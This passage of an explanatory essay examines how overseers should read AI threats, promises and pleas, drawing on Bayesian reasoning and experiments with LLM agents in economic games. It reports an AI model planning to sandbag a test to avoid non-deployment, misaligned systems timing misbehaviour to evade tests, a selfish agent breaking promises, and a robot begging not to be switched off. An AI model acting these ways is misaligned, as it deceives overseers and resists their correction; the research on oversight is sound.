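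*Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* (Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, 2013) attributes both patterns to people's beliefs about how common a behaviour is. Gross dishonesty and great ability are both rare, and participants gave rarer behaviour more weight. The pill checker's errors were rarer than its successes, which may explain why the pharmacists reacted most to its errors even though they were judging ability.

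However, a signal's rarity is only a rough guide to how informative it is. Signing reports in Latin is very rare, but if good and bad agents do it equally rarely, the engineer learns nothing from it about an agent's intentions.

The extra weight on bad acts may also apply only to extreme ones. When Rusconi and colleagues asked about moderate traits and behaviour, participants thought a fair person was more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly. If so, a minor unfair act is weak evidence that someone is unfair, because fair people commit such acts too. Rusconi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wojciszke and colleagues in which extremely bad acts, such as causing an accident and running away, outweighed extremely good ones. Mildly bad acts, such as pushing to the front of a queue, did not outweigh mildly good ones.

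*Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) found that people gave no extra weight to bad acts in three experiments with everyday behaviour. In the first, 72 students learned ten things, one at a time, about each of eight fictitious neighbours, and rated each neighbour's warmth from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by 19 points for mostly warm neighbours and fell by 22 for mostly cold ones, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. Warm behaviour influenced the students' predictions of what the neighbours would do in future more than cold behaviour did.

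An overseer has better grounds for reacting strongly to a threat to publish a customer list than to a small evasion about why a task ran late, because a well-behaved agent should almost never make such a threat but might well be evasive about a delay.

### A model that can play the villain

The psychologists' account assumes that an honest person rarely does anything seriously dishonest, even for a reward. This assumption doesn't fit language models well. A capable, well-behaved model will write a blackmailer's letter for a novelist who asks for one. Nearly every good system produces the threat in that setting, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

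*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real cases of AI scheming in online posts, makes similar allowances in its scoring rules. A report normally scores zero if the user deliberately engineered the behaviour, unless the AI went beyond what the prompt set up. Extended role-play about a machine "breaking free" is not credible evidence either. Behaviour from an explicit safety test can count, but the rules cap its score unless the finding is exceptional.

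Role-play can still cause harm. An agent that manages customer records might pick up the part of a vengeful employee from text in its files and, if it has permission to publish, make the customer list public, even without any lasting intention. The engineer may therefore do better to ask whether systems that write threats during ordinary work cause harm more often than systems that don't.

Kovařík and colleagues' argument similarly requires only that a system behave as if it were reasoning strategically. They compare such a system to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test was over.

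Role-play weakens evidence of an AI system's intentions more than evidence of its abilities. An agent that quotes real customer records in a threat has access to those records, even if it is playing a part. Failures are less informative about ability, because a capable system can fail on purpose. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 plans to give some wrong answers on a biology test because a high score would prevent its deployment, then reconsiders and submits correct ones.

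### When suspicion justifies action

An overseer also has to decide what to do about her suspicion, and that depends on what her mistakes would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the system is bad, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Stopping the system has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and letting it run has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stopping is cheaper when *p* is above the threshold

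*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *p*\* is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. In the invented example, the overseer should let the system run after the promise (4.7%) and after the provoked threat (5.6%), and stop it after the threat in ordinary use (51%). Because she starts at 5%, any signal with a likelihood ratio above about 2.1 would raise her estimate above 10%.

A milder response has a lower threshold. If pausing the system for an inspection did half as much harm as a false alarm and protected her just as well, *p*\* would fall to 0.5 / (0.5 + 9), or 5.3%. The provoked threat would then justify a pause, even though it barely changed her opinion of the system.

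So a shutdown doesn't show that the overseer overestimated the danger. If she stops a system whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above 10%, she will stop one at 11% even though she thinks it is probably harmless. Researchers who record only her decision could mistake this caution for negativity bias. The consequences of a mistake may also affect what people believe, as well as what they decide. Rusconi and colleagues suggest that people expect lapses from moral people partly to protect themselves, since wrongly distrusting someone is safer than wrongly trusting them.

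Signal detection theory separately measures an overseer's sensitivity (d′), which is how well she tells flawed work from sound work, and her criterion, which is her response threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the theory to five AI models that checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Customer reviews on the screen always exposed any error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work.

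Together, the five models caught over 99% of the errors however detailed the claims were. But as the claims grew more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two stronger models barely changed. The experiment shows that an overseer can become more willing to reject work without getting better at spotting errors, but it doesn't show how human overseers would respond, because no people took part.

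### Unknown likelihoods and systems that adapt

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the real likelihoods. To establish that 0.5% of good systems make threats, researchers would need many systems known to be good. Research on scheming doesn't yet supply such figures. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that many of these studies have no control condition, and that random variation can make a model fall short of perfect behaviour without any bad intent. Without a control condition, a study can show that a model misbehaved, but not how often a harmless model would have done the same.

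An overseer can sometimes reach a decision with only rough estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can sometimes put reasonable upper and lower bounds on a likelihood ratio even when the likelihoods themselves are vague. If the overseer starts with a 5% suspicion that the system is bad, and believes only that a threat in ordinary use is 5 to 100 times as common among bad systems as among good ones, her suspicion should rise to between 21% and 84%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 10% threshold. For the provoked threat, a ratio between 0.9 and 1.5 gives 4.5% to 7.3%, all of it below the threshold. Her initial 5% is also a guess, but with a ratio of 20, a threat would take her past 10% from any starting point above about 0.6%. Even without numbers, she can ask whether a well-behaved system in the same situation would have sent the same message.

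A more troubling objection is that a system may learn how overseers respond to threats and stop making them. If only 1% of bad systems made threats, instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 2. A threat would then raise the overseer's estimate that the system is bad to only 9.5%, just below her threshold, and the absence of threats would reassure her even less than before.

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to examine what testing can achieve against a system that anticipates it. A misaligned system that can tell tests from real use can pass every test and then misbehave freely, so passing is no evidence of alignment. If the system can't tell them apart, it runs the same risk by misbehaving in either.

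A misaligned coding assistant that wants to write as much insecure code as possible, but can't recognise the 1,000 tests, does best by misbehaving in about one case in 1,001. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time, so a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. But the tests still force it to do less harm. If the company goes on to use such an assistant 10,000 times, it will get about 10 pieces of insecure code, compared with 100 from an assistant that misbehaves in 1% of cases.

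## Do people believe an AI that says it will cooperate?

If untrustworthy AI systems promise to cooperate as readily as trustworthy ones, a promise should hardly change anyone's opinion of a system. Researchers test how much weight people give such promises by paying them to play economic games with a machine. A player who trusts the wrong partner loses money, so her choices show how much she trusts the machine's promise.

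### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) used the following points in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 70 each | player 10, partner 80 |
| Player defects | player 80, partner 10 | 40 each |

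A player always earns more by defecting, 10 points more if her partner cooperates and 30 more if the partner defects. But each player gets only 40 if both defect, compared with 70 if both cooperate.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a less valuable hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other hunts a hare gets nothing. Cooperating is the most profitable choice for a hunter who is confident that the other will cooperate too.

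In the trust game, the first player can keep a sum of money or hand it to the second. Money she hands over grows, often tripling, and the second player decides how much to give back.

Hunting the stag or handing over money mostly shows that a player expects her partner to cooperate. Returning money shows that she feels she owes her partner something, because by then she has nothing more to gain. A player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma reflects both expectation and obligation, because even if she completely believes her partner's promise, she still earns 10 points more by breaking her own. So if people defect against a machine, they may doubt its promise, or they may believe it and take advantage.

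People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. It also occurs outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues point out that drivers refuse right of way to self-driving cars more often than to human drivers.

### An agent that sometimes broke its word

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities and registered their plans in advance. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Before choosing, the two players each sent two messages. The partner was either another student or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with one of three personas. The researchers told the cooperative agent to care about its partner's points and feelings, the selfish agent to care only about its own points, and the fair agent to value both players' interests but put its own somewhat first.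 They did not tell any agent to make, keep or break a promise.

Half of the students knew whether they were playing humans or "intelligent machines". These are their results:

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements the student broke | Student's rating of partner's trustworthiness (−3 to 3) | Students' cooperation, compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
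| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | −0.59 | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% | 1.45 | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 0% | 68.2% | 2.42 | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% | −1.42 | 26.5 points lower |

Only the fair agent's shortfall was too small to be statistically significant, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it overcame the machine penalty. (The margin of error still allows a shortfall of up to 13 points.)

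The students could tell selfish agents from cooperative ones only by what the agents did from round to round. In an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), Wang and colleagues report that selfish agents declared an intention to cooperate 99.4% of the time and cooperative agents 100% of the time. The students' ratings suggest that they had learned the difference by the end, since they rated the cooperative agent almost four points higher than the selfish one.

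Students rated the cooperative agent far more trustworthy than they rated one another, but cooperated with it much less. They gave the ratings after the last round, so some may have doubted the agent at first. But doubt can't be the main reason they cheated a partner that never cheated them. Many seem to have believed its promises and taken the extra 10 points anyway.

### What made the fair agent different?

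Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agent's success to strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. People are used to this behavior in one another, so they apply human norms to an agent that shows it. The surveys fit this account. Students who had played with the fair agent gave the highest estimates of how often other students cooperated. Those who had played with the cooperative agent disagreed about whether others would repay its kindness or exploit it. They also rated it less intelligent than a human, while the fair agent scored about the same as a human.

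Calculated self-interest doesn't explain the result. After an agreement, a student gained 10 points by defecting against the cooperative agent. Defecting against the fair agent, which broke about one agreement in ten, gained about 12 points on average (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30). Students therefore gave up slightly more points when they cooperated with the fair agent.

It is much less clear whether the broken promises themselves helped. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve on which human cooperation first rises and then falls as agents break more promises. But the points at zero come from the cooperative agent, and most of the rest come from the fair and selfish agents, so the curve largely reflects differences between three personas, which also varied in what they wrote and how they bargained. The experiment did not include an agent with the fair persona that always kept its word, which would have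 separated the effect of broken promises from the effect of persona.

Better writing is an unlikely explanation, since students rated the cooperative agent's messages clearer and more courteous than the fair agent's. The number of agreements may matter more. Students broke their word to the fair agent more often than to other students, 56.8% against 45.2%, so at that point a machine penalty remained. The fair agent made up some of the ground by reaching more agreements in the first place. (Its lead there may be smaller than the table suggests, because the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply about 80% for human pairs, not 75.5%.)

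Some of the gap between the fair and cooperative agents could also come from differences between the groups of students. Among the students who knew what they were playing, those who played the fair agent were in Xi'an in March 2024, while the other three groups were in Kunming in April and May. Students in the first of the two fair-agent sessions were older (25 on average) and more often women (78%) than those in any other session.

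In the other half of the experiment, students knew only that their partners might be machines or humans. The groups that met humans and fair agents both played in Xi'an, and their cooperation differed by only 2.2 points. But the fair agent's lead over the cooperative agent shrank from 13 points to 4 and was no longer significant. The evidence that people treat a fair agent much like a human is therefore stronger than the evidence that an agent gains by breaking a few promises.

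### Exploitation without guilt

The way people treated the cooperative agent matches the results of an earlier experiment by Karpus and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos (2026) describe in *Playing Against the Machine*. In one-off games without conversation, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated less with the AI and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

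People generally seem to have weaker feelings about machines than about other people. Anwar and Georgalos report that a review of 138 papers by Chugunova and Sele found weaker emotional responses to machines and less cooperation with them. Anger at betrayal may be weaker too, though this depends on what people think has betrayed them. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, students resented an unfair split when they thought it came from a partner, which was actually a computer program, but not when it came from a lottery. A language model that has just made a promise in fluent sentences probably seems more like a partner than a lottery does.

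Exploitation matters little for overseers, because they seldom gain anything by cheating the agent they supervise. They mainly need to know what to expect of it, so the experiments that measure expectations separately are more relevant to them.

### Expecting less from ChatGPT

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Of its 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games in pairs and the rest tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who kept any winnings from its decisions. In some versions it took over at random, and in others the player chose whether to hand over the decision.

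Where the AI's role was open, the other player made two decisions, one in case a human was deciding and one in case ChatGPT was. These are the averages for the three games described above:

- 62% trusted ChatGPT with their money in the trust game, against 74% who trusted a human.
- 70% hunted the stag when ChatGPT was deciding, against 76% with a human.
- 49% cooperated with ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma, against 56% with a human.

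Participants also returned slightly less money when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. The results were similar in the remaining two games. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses, participants offered less. In a coordination game, where players win by independently picking the same item from a list, fewer participants chose the most popular item.

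The drop in trust and stag hunting suggests that people expected less of ChatGPT. The smaller repayments suggest that they also felt they owed less, even though a real person would receive the money. Questionnaires point to both explanations, since participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans and said they cared less about equality when AI was deciding.

Participants expected too little of the AI. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that ChatGPT usually chose what would earn the two players most between them, except in the coordination game, where it rarely picked the popular answer. Petrova also writes that participants expected the AI to be self-serving, but their ratings don't support so strong a claim. They rated AI only slightly lower than humans for trustworthiness and cooperation (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale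 from 0 to 4), and most still trusted ChatGPT with their money.

Participants who didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they did towards humans, even though they expected many others to hand their decisions to ChatGPT. About 41% of decisions did go to ChatGPT when nobody would find out. Suspecting that AI might be involved therefore had no measurable effect, while an explicit label did. The method may have exaggerated the label's effect, because people who answer for a human and an AI side by side may feel that the two answers ought to differ.

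Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the penalty. But people probably gained that experience by asking it for help, so they would have learned little about how it divides money.

### Choosing between a human and a generous bot

An overseer can question a system before deciding whether to rely on it. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, gave 675 people a game that comes closer to this situation. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and two candidates. She could ask each candidate a question, read their one-sentence replies, and then invest her points in one of them or keep them. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned the number it had decided on. Afterwards, the selector saw what both candidates would have returned.

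In the first study, some groups contained only humans. In others, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nobody told the selectors. The bots had no instructions about strategy, but they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates in the same groups. A selector thus made about 9 points by investing in a bot and between 1 and 2 by investing in a human. The bots were also easy to spot because their replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for humans.

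Selectors did not learn to invest in whoever wrote the longer reply, though they could have. When they invested, they chose humans 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They missed the best available option in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the groups without bots.

Jiang and colleagues also asked selectors how much they expected each candidate to return. On average, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots, over 5 points less than the bots actually returned. Their expectations of humans were about right in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans who returned only 9.7. Selectors had noticed generous returns but attributed them to humans as well as bots. When Jiang and colleagues took these beliefs into account, they found no further bias against bots, so the selectors chose sensibly given their mistaken beliefs.

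This is a clear case of what Lee and See call poor resolution. The human candidates gained a reputation that the bots had earned, which shows that undeserved trust can arise without false promises.

In the second study, all selectors knew that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups an icon marked which ones were. At first, selectors avoided the marked bots. Over the ten rounds this reversed, and the bots came to win more investments than the humans. The icon let selectors connect what they had seen to the right kind of candidate, which made their estimates of the bots more accurate, though not fully correct.

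### Repeated games with a talking partner

In the experiments described so far, players met each partner only once. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner. Each player earned 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. Everyone played seven of these games, either against another person or against GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, and knew which they were playing. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the previous ones.

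Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with it once, before the first round of each game, they cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated in 76% of rounds, so people did not cooperate less with the AI than with humans. The difference between AI and human partners was only marginally significant, and it almost disappeared in the last three games.

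GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation about as often with chat (89% to 100% of games) as without it (at least 98%). But in the opening round, before the partner had done anything in that game, about 58% of people cooperated without chat and 92% did after a single conversation. This is the most direct evidence in any of these experiments that people act on an AI's word, although from the second game on, they had also seen how GPT-5.2 behaved in earlier games.

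Location and talking time may explain part of the difference. Anwar and Georgalos ran the sessions without chat in Birmingham and those with AI chat in Lancaster. The human pairs, also in Birmingham, had 40 seconds to talk each round, while people talking to the AI had 120. Neither factor seems large enough to explain a 35-point increase, but either could explain the AI's small lead over human partners.

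When cooperation collapsed, the person defected first in 99.6% of games without chat and in 82% to 95% of games with chat.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated what strategies people followed. When chat was available before every round, the largest group of those playing a human fitted tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. The largest group of those playing the AI fitted unconditional cooperation, which would be an alarming habit in an overseer. But the two strategies are hard to tell apart when the partner almost never defects. Only about one round in six against the talking AI came after any defection, and in the rest a player following either strategy would cooperate.

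### Promises and threats in the chats

Before a game against the AI, 39% of people's chats contained a promise and 11% contained a threat to punish defection. When people could chat every round, those figures fell to 27% and 2%. People talking to another human promised in 45% of chats and never threatened. Anwar and Georgalos suggest people may have talked more strategically to the AI because it sent them long strategic messages.

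They also conclude that participants keep their promises but carry out their threats only half the time. The result for threats seems to be mostly about GPT-5.2. The analysis pools human and AI speakers, and when chat was available every round, people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 chat turns that contained a threat, based on the published percentages. The result rests on 108 threats from those chats that the partner then tested, so at most a small fraction of them can have come from people. The finding that participants usually keep promises to cooperate as long as their partner does has the same weakness.

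By the same arithmetic, about 98% of the AI's chats before a game contained a promise and about 95% contained a threat to punish defection. In effect, the AI told people that it would cooperate if they did and stop if they didn't, and most of them cooperated. Because this one advanced model nearly always made the promise and the threat together, nobody can tell how much weight people gave to each.

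Even crude conversation may increase cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Crandall and colleagues in which ready-made messages from a machine roughly doubled mutual cooperation. They also cite Bogliacino and colleagues, who found that people believed an individual AI-written promise less than a human one, but that AI-written promises were more frequent and overall trust was about the same.

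### Why the results differ

People cooperated little with a completely reliable agent in one experiment and a lot with an almost completely reliable one in another. Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a player in the repeated game believes GPT-5.2 will cooperate until she defects and then stop. A game lasts five rounds on average, so she earns about 5 × 30 = 150 points if she always cooperates. If she always defects, she earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in all. She therefore does better by cooperating, even if she cares nothing about the AI. In the one-off game that Wang and colleagues used, a player who believes the AI will cooperate earns 10 more points by defecting. High cooperation in a repeated game is therefore better evidence that people believe the AI than low cooperation in a one-off game is that they don't.

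Who gets the machine's winnings may also matter. GPT-4 could not use its points in the Chinese experiment, so a student who cheated it could feel that she had harmed nobody. When a real person collected what ChatGPT won, the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma was 7 points, compared with 17 for the cooperative agent. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to who got the winnings, but the gap fits the finding that people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine.

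Disclosure had opposite effects depending on what people could learn afterwards. The players who faced ChatGPT in one-off games knew they were playing an AI but could judge it only by their prior opinion of AI, which was a little too low. The selectors saw the bot icon for ten rounds and could learn how players with that icon behaved. Something similar happened in the repeated game, even without conversation, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. An engineer with a new agent is in a similar position to the ChatGPT players, but after a few weeks of reading its logs she is closer to the selectors.

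The least studied of these influences is what people think an AI wants. Dvorak and colleagues measured this and found that people expected somewhat less kindness from an AI. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask their participants what they expected from GPT-5.2, and say they cannot explain why people treated it as they did. Some may have thought it was programmed to be helpful, and others may simply have seen that it followed the rule it announced.

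Most of the machines in these experiments deserved more trust than people gave them at the start, so believing their promises was usually the right decision. The exception was the selfish agent, which reached agreements in almost as many rounds as the cooperative agent but broke seven out of ten of them. Students learned that it was unreliable by losing points to it, but an overseer whose agent has permission to delete customer records may not have ten rounds to learn whether it keeps its promises.

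## What do people do when an AI threatens them or pleads with them?

In the games run by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 combined its threats with promises, so the results can't show what a threat achieves by itself. Other experiments come somewhat closer, either by varying how harshly a machine addressed its partner or by having a machine beg people not to switch it off or leave. Most of these experiments predate today's language models and used scripted messages.

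People who receive a threat or plea from an AI may comply with its request, like it, or trust it to behave well. Liking here means thinking well of the AI and wanting to deal with it again. One reaction can occur without the others. A shopkeeper who empties the till for a robber complies with him but neither likes nor trusts him.

### A program that announces its punishments

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built a game-playing program, S#, that threatens and scolds its partners. It has 13 ready-made strategies and switches between them based on how many points they earn. Five of them offer the partner a deal, such as cooperating in every round, and punish a partner who breaks it.

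S# can't write sentences of its own. It picks from a fixed list of 19 messages, and each strategy has a chart of which message to send after which event. For a strategy that offers a deal, the chart works like this:

- At the start, S# proposes the deal and threatens to punish a partner who doesn't keep to it.
- If the partner keeps to the deal, S# sends praise.
- If the partner breaks it, S# complains. If the partner also gained by breaking it, S# announces a punishment.
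- While the punishment lasts, S# sends messages that express pleasure at the partner's losses.
- Afterwards it sends a message of forgiveness and offers the deal again.

One of S#'s threats reads "Do as I say, or I'll punish you", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*. BYU News, from the university where Crandall works, quotes one reply to a partner who backs out of a deal as "Curse you!" If a partner keeps ignoring its proposals, S# stops sending messages, because people also use silence to show displeasure.

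When a partner breaks a deal, S# defects until the partner's total since the breach is lower than it would have been if the partner had kept the deal. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might pay each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. A partner who defects once while S# cooperates gains 2 points by breaking the deal. After one round of punishment, in which both defect, she is level, with 5 + 1 = 6 points against 3 + 3 = 6. After two rounds she has 7 points against 9, and the punishment ends.

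A threat from S# usually predicts accurately what the program will do. It takes no effort to send, but the program derives it from the strategy it is about to follow, and the partner can check it within a few rounds.

In an early trial without messages, people and the program underlying S# both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. In the final experiment, Crandall and colleagues had 66 volunteers play three games against each other and against S#, on a screen that hid the partner's identity. Allowing messages doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated. S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, and people sent more praise. Even so, the volunteers rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clarity of intentions and the usefulness of its messages, and many could not tell it from a person.

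This doesn't show that the threats caused the increase, because Crandall and colleagues tested all 19 messages together against no messages, and cooperation also doubled between pairs of people, who threatened less. A better explanation may be that each side could learn from the messages what the other planned to do. S# had an advantage because it usually carried out its proposals, while a sizable share of the volunteers broke some of theirs. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people could have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S# programs if they had kept their word and had not abandoned cooperation once it had started.

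### Friendly, neutral and rude versions of one program

In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People*, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018) studied the tone of the messages by giving the program S# four styles of speaking. In the friendly style, it followed the self-help author Dale Carnegie's advice to praise others and avoid criticising them. In the neutral style, it stated plans and facts. In the rude style, it belittled its partner and claimed the credit for good results. In the silent style, it sent nothing but still took account of what its partner wrote.

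The friendly, neutral and rude versions could all announce a punishment. If a partner profited from defecting, the friendly version mentioned an "expected penalty" after which both could return to cooperating, the neutral version said it would punish her, and the rude version said she would regret it. They differed more when urging a partner to follow a plan. The friendly version pointed out that both sides would benefit, the neutral one warned of punishment, and the rude one wrote "listen to me or U WILL REGRET BEING BORN".

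Oudah and colleagues recruited 96 people at a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Each played four games of 50 rounds, facing a partner with a different style in each game, without knowing whether the partner was a person or a program. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, and another was Chicken, in which a player does best by holding out while the other gives way, but both get nothing if both hold out. In the third game, the players did best by taking turns at the larger prize. The fourth had no stable outcome, because one of the players could always gain by switching. Participants typically earned $15 to $25, depending on their points.

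Half of the participants encountered the styles in S#, and the other half in a more lenient program. When a partner took advantage of it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time, compared with 27% for the lenient program.

Every talking style, including the rude one, got more cooperation from people and earned more points than silence. S# earned more points than the lenient program in each of the three talking styles. Insults and threats didn't stop people from cooperating, at least when the alternative was a silent partner, but they weren't necessary either, because the friendly and neutral styles also did very well.

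Liking followed a different pattern. Oudah and colleagues asked participants whether they would play with the partner again, which partner was their favourite, and how they rated its character. The rude and silent versions of S# did badly. The friendly and neutral versions did well and did not differ on any measure. Participants rated these two versions as highly as the lenient program, even though they earned less with S#, so people may still like a partner that punishes them if it is civil about it.

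A second experiment, with 48 people at Brigham Young University in Utah, helps explain why talking worked. Oudah and colleagues removed the program's ability to propose plans and to understand its partner's proposals, but kept the friendly chatter. This version did no better than the silent one on any measure, so most of the benefit of talking seems to have come from the plans. People still liked a friendly partner better than a rude one when neither could propose plans.

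The ratings are weak evidence about trust because Oudah and colleagues averaged "trustworthy" with seven other traits, including "likable", "forgiving" and "vengeful", into a single character score. A participant could have found the rude program unpleasant and still trusted it to do what it announced.

### Smiles from generous and greedy partners

People may draw conclusions from a pleasant or unpleasant message even when it states no plan. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) tested this with faces. In the study, 321 people in the United States played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer script with an animated face. The participants believed their partner was another person.

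The script followed one of two strategies. The generous strategy always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after she had defected. The extortionate strategy defected first, then cooperated just often enough that the participant earned the most by cooperating but never earned more than the script. The script never issued a threat, so the extortion came only from how it played.

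The face also followed one of two patterns. The cooperative face showed joy when both players had cooperated, and regret when the script had taken advantage of the participant. The competitive face showed regret in the first case and joy in the second. Both faces showed anger when the participant had taken advantage of the script, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of anger.

With the generous partner, people cooperated more when the face was cooperative than when it was competitive. With the extortionate partner, the face made no detectable difference. It is less certain that the face's effect depended on the partner's strategy, because the standard test for this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). De Melo and Terada got a much stronger result when they tested whether the generous partner with the cooperative face drew more cooperation than the other three combinations.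 But people cooperated far more with the generous partner whichever face it had, and that alone would help produce such a result.

De Melo and Terada propose that a partner's facial expressions affect people's choices because people use them to infer what the partner wants. The same smile can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on what has just happened. A partner who smiles after mutual cooperation seems content with a fair result and will probably cooperate again, while one who smiles after taking advantage of the other person seems to have wanted that outcome.

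To check this, they asked participants after every round how likely the partner was to cooperate next. The type of face changed cooperation by about 10 percentage points overall, and the participants' expectations accounted for a little over half of that. What remained once the analysis allowed for those expectations was too small to be significant. The strategy mattered much more, with a difference of about 31 points. Expectations accounted for most of it, and the joy that participants said they felt accounted for much of the rest. (De Melo and Terada recorded these expectations but did not control them, so some people may have decided to cooperate first and then reported a hopeful forecast to match.)

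The extortionist's cooperative expressions may have failed because people didn't believe them. Participants rated these expressions as less genuine when they came from the extortionate partner, but rated competitive expressions as equally genuine from both partners. De Melo and Terada add that emotional displays tend to matter when a partner's behaviour is ambiguous, and the extortionist's behaviour was not. Overseers ought to discount friendly language in roughly the same way when an agent's log already contains evidence of cheating.

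In a more recent comparison, Anwar and Georgalos conclude that cooperation with the language model GPT-5.2 did not require emotional language or humanlike cues. Together with the failure of friendly chatter that contained no plans, this suggests that people in repeated games respond mainly to information about what the machine will do. Emotion can supply some of that information when there is no better source.

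### A robot that objects to being switched off

A plea not to be switched off counts as a threatening signal because it resists oversight, even though it sounds harmless. The AI is asking the overseer to give up one of her most important powers.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested such a plea on 85 people in Germany, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Participants thought they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room chose the robot's replies from a script.

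The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. The robot was sociable with some participants, telling jokes and stories about itself, and purely functional with others. At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and told them it was scared. For the rest, it stayed silent.

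After the objection, 13 of 43 people left the robot on. Without it, only 1 of 42 did. A single plea thus raised the share from 2% to 30%, though most people switched the robot off anyway. Those who did so took the following average times to make their first attempt:

| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

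Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to cause the longest delay. They suggest that the sociable robot's objection fitted with the rest of what it had said, while an outburst of fear from a functional robot surprised people and needed explaining. The times for the functional robot that objected also varied widely, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average.

The 14 people who left the robot on gave their reasons in writing, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it. Six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the conversation would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. Nobody gave as a reason that the robot would behave well if it stayed on. Horstmann and colleagues did not measure trust in the robot, and the participants had no safety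 reason to switch it off.

Liking the robot doesn't explain why people left it on either. People liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress after deciding whether to switch it off. But the sociable manner had no significant effect on whether they left it on, and liking didn't account for how long they hesitated. Their existing attitudes to robots and technology made more difference. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about the same time whether or not the robot objected, while people who were keen on technology hesitated longer when it did. Horstmann and colleagues think some of these enthusiasts may have been waiting to see what the robot would do next.

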